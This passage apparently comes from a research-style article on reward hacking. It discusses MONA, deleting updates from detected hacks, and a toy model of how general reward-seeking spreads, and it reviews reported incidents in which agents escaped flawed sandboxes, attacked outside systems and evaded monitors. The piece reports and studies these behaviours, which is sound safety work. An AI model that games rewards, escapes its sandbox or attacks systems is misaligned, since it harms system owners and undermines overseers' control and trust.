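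MONA's protection also depends on where the approval comes from. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the results after a fixed copy of the model finished the task, the hidden signals about nationality came back. Because this approval depended on outcomes, training could again reinforce an early step for its later effects.

These experiments support OpenAI's explanation of how shortcuts spread during training. The agent that copied the hidden library had to find a way in before it could submit the answer, and ordinary training credited that first step with the final reward. But the language models in these experiments took only two steps, so the results don't show that a gradient could have produced a plan as long as the one in July.

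MONA also has little effect on run-time planning. It removes the incentive that training creates for multi-step hacks, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that a model with goals of its own could still pursue them. It doesn't prevent single-step hacks. It may also reduce performance, because the agent can't learn a good strategy that the overseer fails to recognise. Their example is a move by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo that looked like a mistake to expert players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems.

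### Removing what the hacks taught

In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) tested the role of the gradient more directly. When a monitor detected a hack during training, their method applied the resulting update to a separate set of parameters, which they deleted after training.

Deleting the updates from detected hacks could prevent reward hacking, including hacks the monitor couldn't detect, while the model still learned the intended task. Those updates had apparently contained much of what the model needed for the undetected hacks, so rewarding a shortcut can teach a model more than that shortcut. The experiments used small models and simple monitors, but seeing the behaviour disappear when the updates are deleted is stronger evidence of cause than seeing it become more frequent during training.

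Penalising detected hacks can teach a model to hack in ways the monitor misses. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed, but the models involved in July kept finding new ones.

### Why general habits spread

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), a joint project with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces trait selection decomposition, a framework for measuring the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The paper predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

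Suppose each task has its own shortcut, which the model uses in one attempt in 1,000. The model also has a general strategy that works on every task, such as looking for weaknesses in the environment, but it uses this in only one attempt in a million. Each update on a task doubles the odds of any strategy that succeeds there. If all the training is on one task, the odds of both strategies double with each update, so the shortcut stays a thousand times as common as the general strategy.

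If the same updates are spread over eleven tasks, each shortcut gains only from updates on its own task, while the general strategy gains from all of them. After one update on each task, every shortcut has doubled in frequency once, to about one attempt in 500. The general strategy started out far rarer, but it has doubled eleven times and is also at about one in 500. After a second update on each task, it accounts for roughly four attempts in five.

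This assumes an exact gradient. A real learner would first have to sample a behaviour that appears once in a million attempts, although large training runs do include that many attempts. It also assumes that strengthening the strategy on one task strengthens it equally on the others. *Physics of RL* analyses a more careful toy model and reaches a similar conclusion. Enough variety in training could make reward-seeking reasoning dominant however rare it was at the start, but the rarer it was, the more variety was needed.

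The same argument could explain why OpenAI's repairs to individual tasks didn't remove the habit of looking for workarounds when a task stalls. Fixing a broken task removes the reward for its particular shortcut, but the general habit may have earned reward on thousands of tasks, and training keeps strengthening it as long as some of them remain broken. Legitimate forms of the habit, such as finding a more efficient method, are also part of what makes an agent useful.

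The evidence from real models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that later versions of o3 were more inclined to do what their grader rewarded. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. Olmo 3 may have had too little reinforcement learning, or too little variety in it, for the effect to appear. The o3 result may also depend on something particular to OpenAI's training.

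### Faulty sandboxes and missing safeguards

The July escape was possible because the sandboxes were badly built. OpenAI had connected supposedly isolated agents to a flawed shared service, and the same agents would have achieved nothing in a properly sealed environment. But bad construction doesn't explain why the agents looked for an exit, or why some of them found flaws that nobody had known about. The September incident is further evidence against blaming the July incident on bad construction alone, because OpenAI had spent weeks strengthening its controls by then.

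The missing safeguards mattered too. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI gave its models the standing instructions and supporting software that it uses in its products. The models' tendency to attack outside systems during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100. Instructions alone don't change a model's parameters, so training had reinforced a tendency that depends heavily on context.

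A 100-fold reduction may not be enough when a company runs tens of thousands of agents. If the same reduction had applied to the 1,200 agents on the message board, about a dozen would still have taken part, and one was enough to start the board. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Such an alert would have stopped the plan from succeeding without making the agents any less likely to form it.

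To find out how much the rewarded shortcuts contributed, someone would have to train a similar model without the broken tasks and give it the same evaluation. OpenAI has restricted access to the research model, and Wijk and colleagues were never able to run it. The Decoder reports that METR now wants outside investigators to have access to the models involved in serious incidents and the data used to train them.
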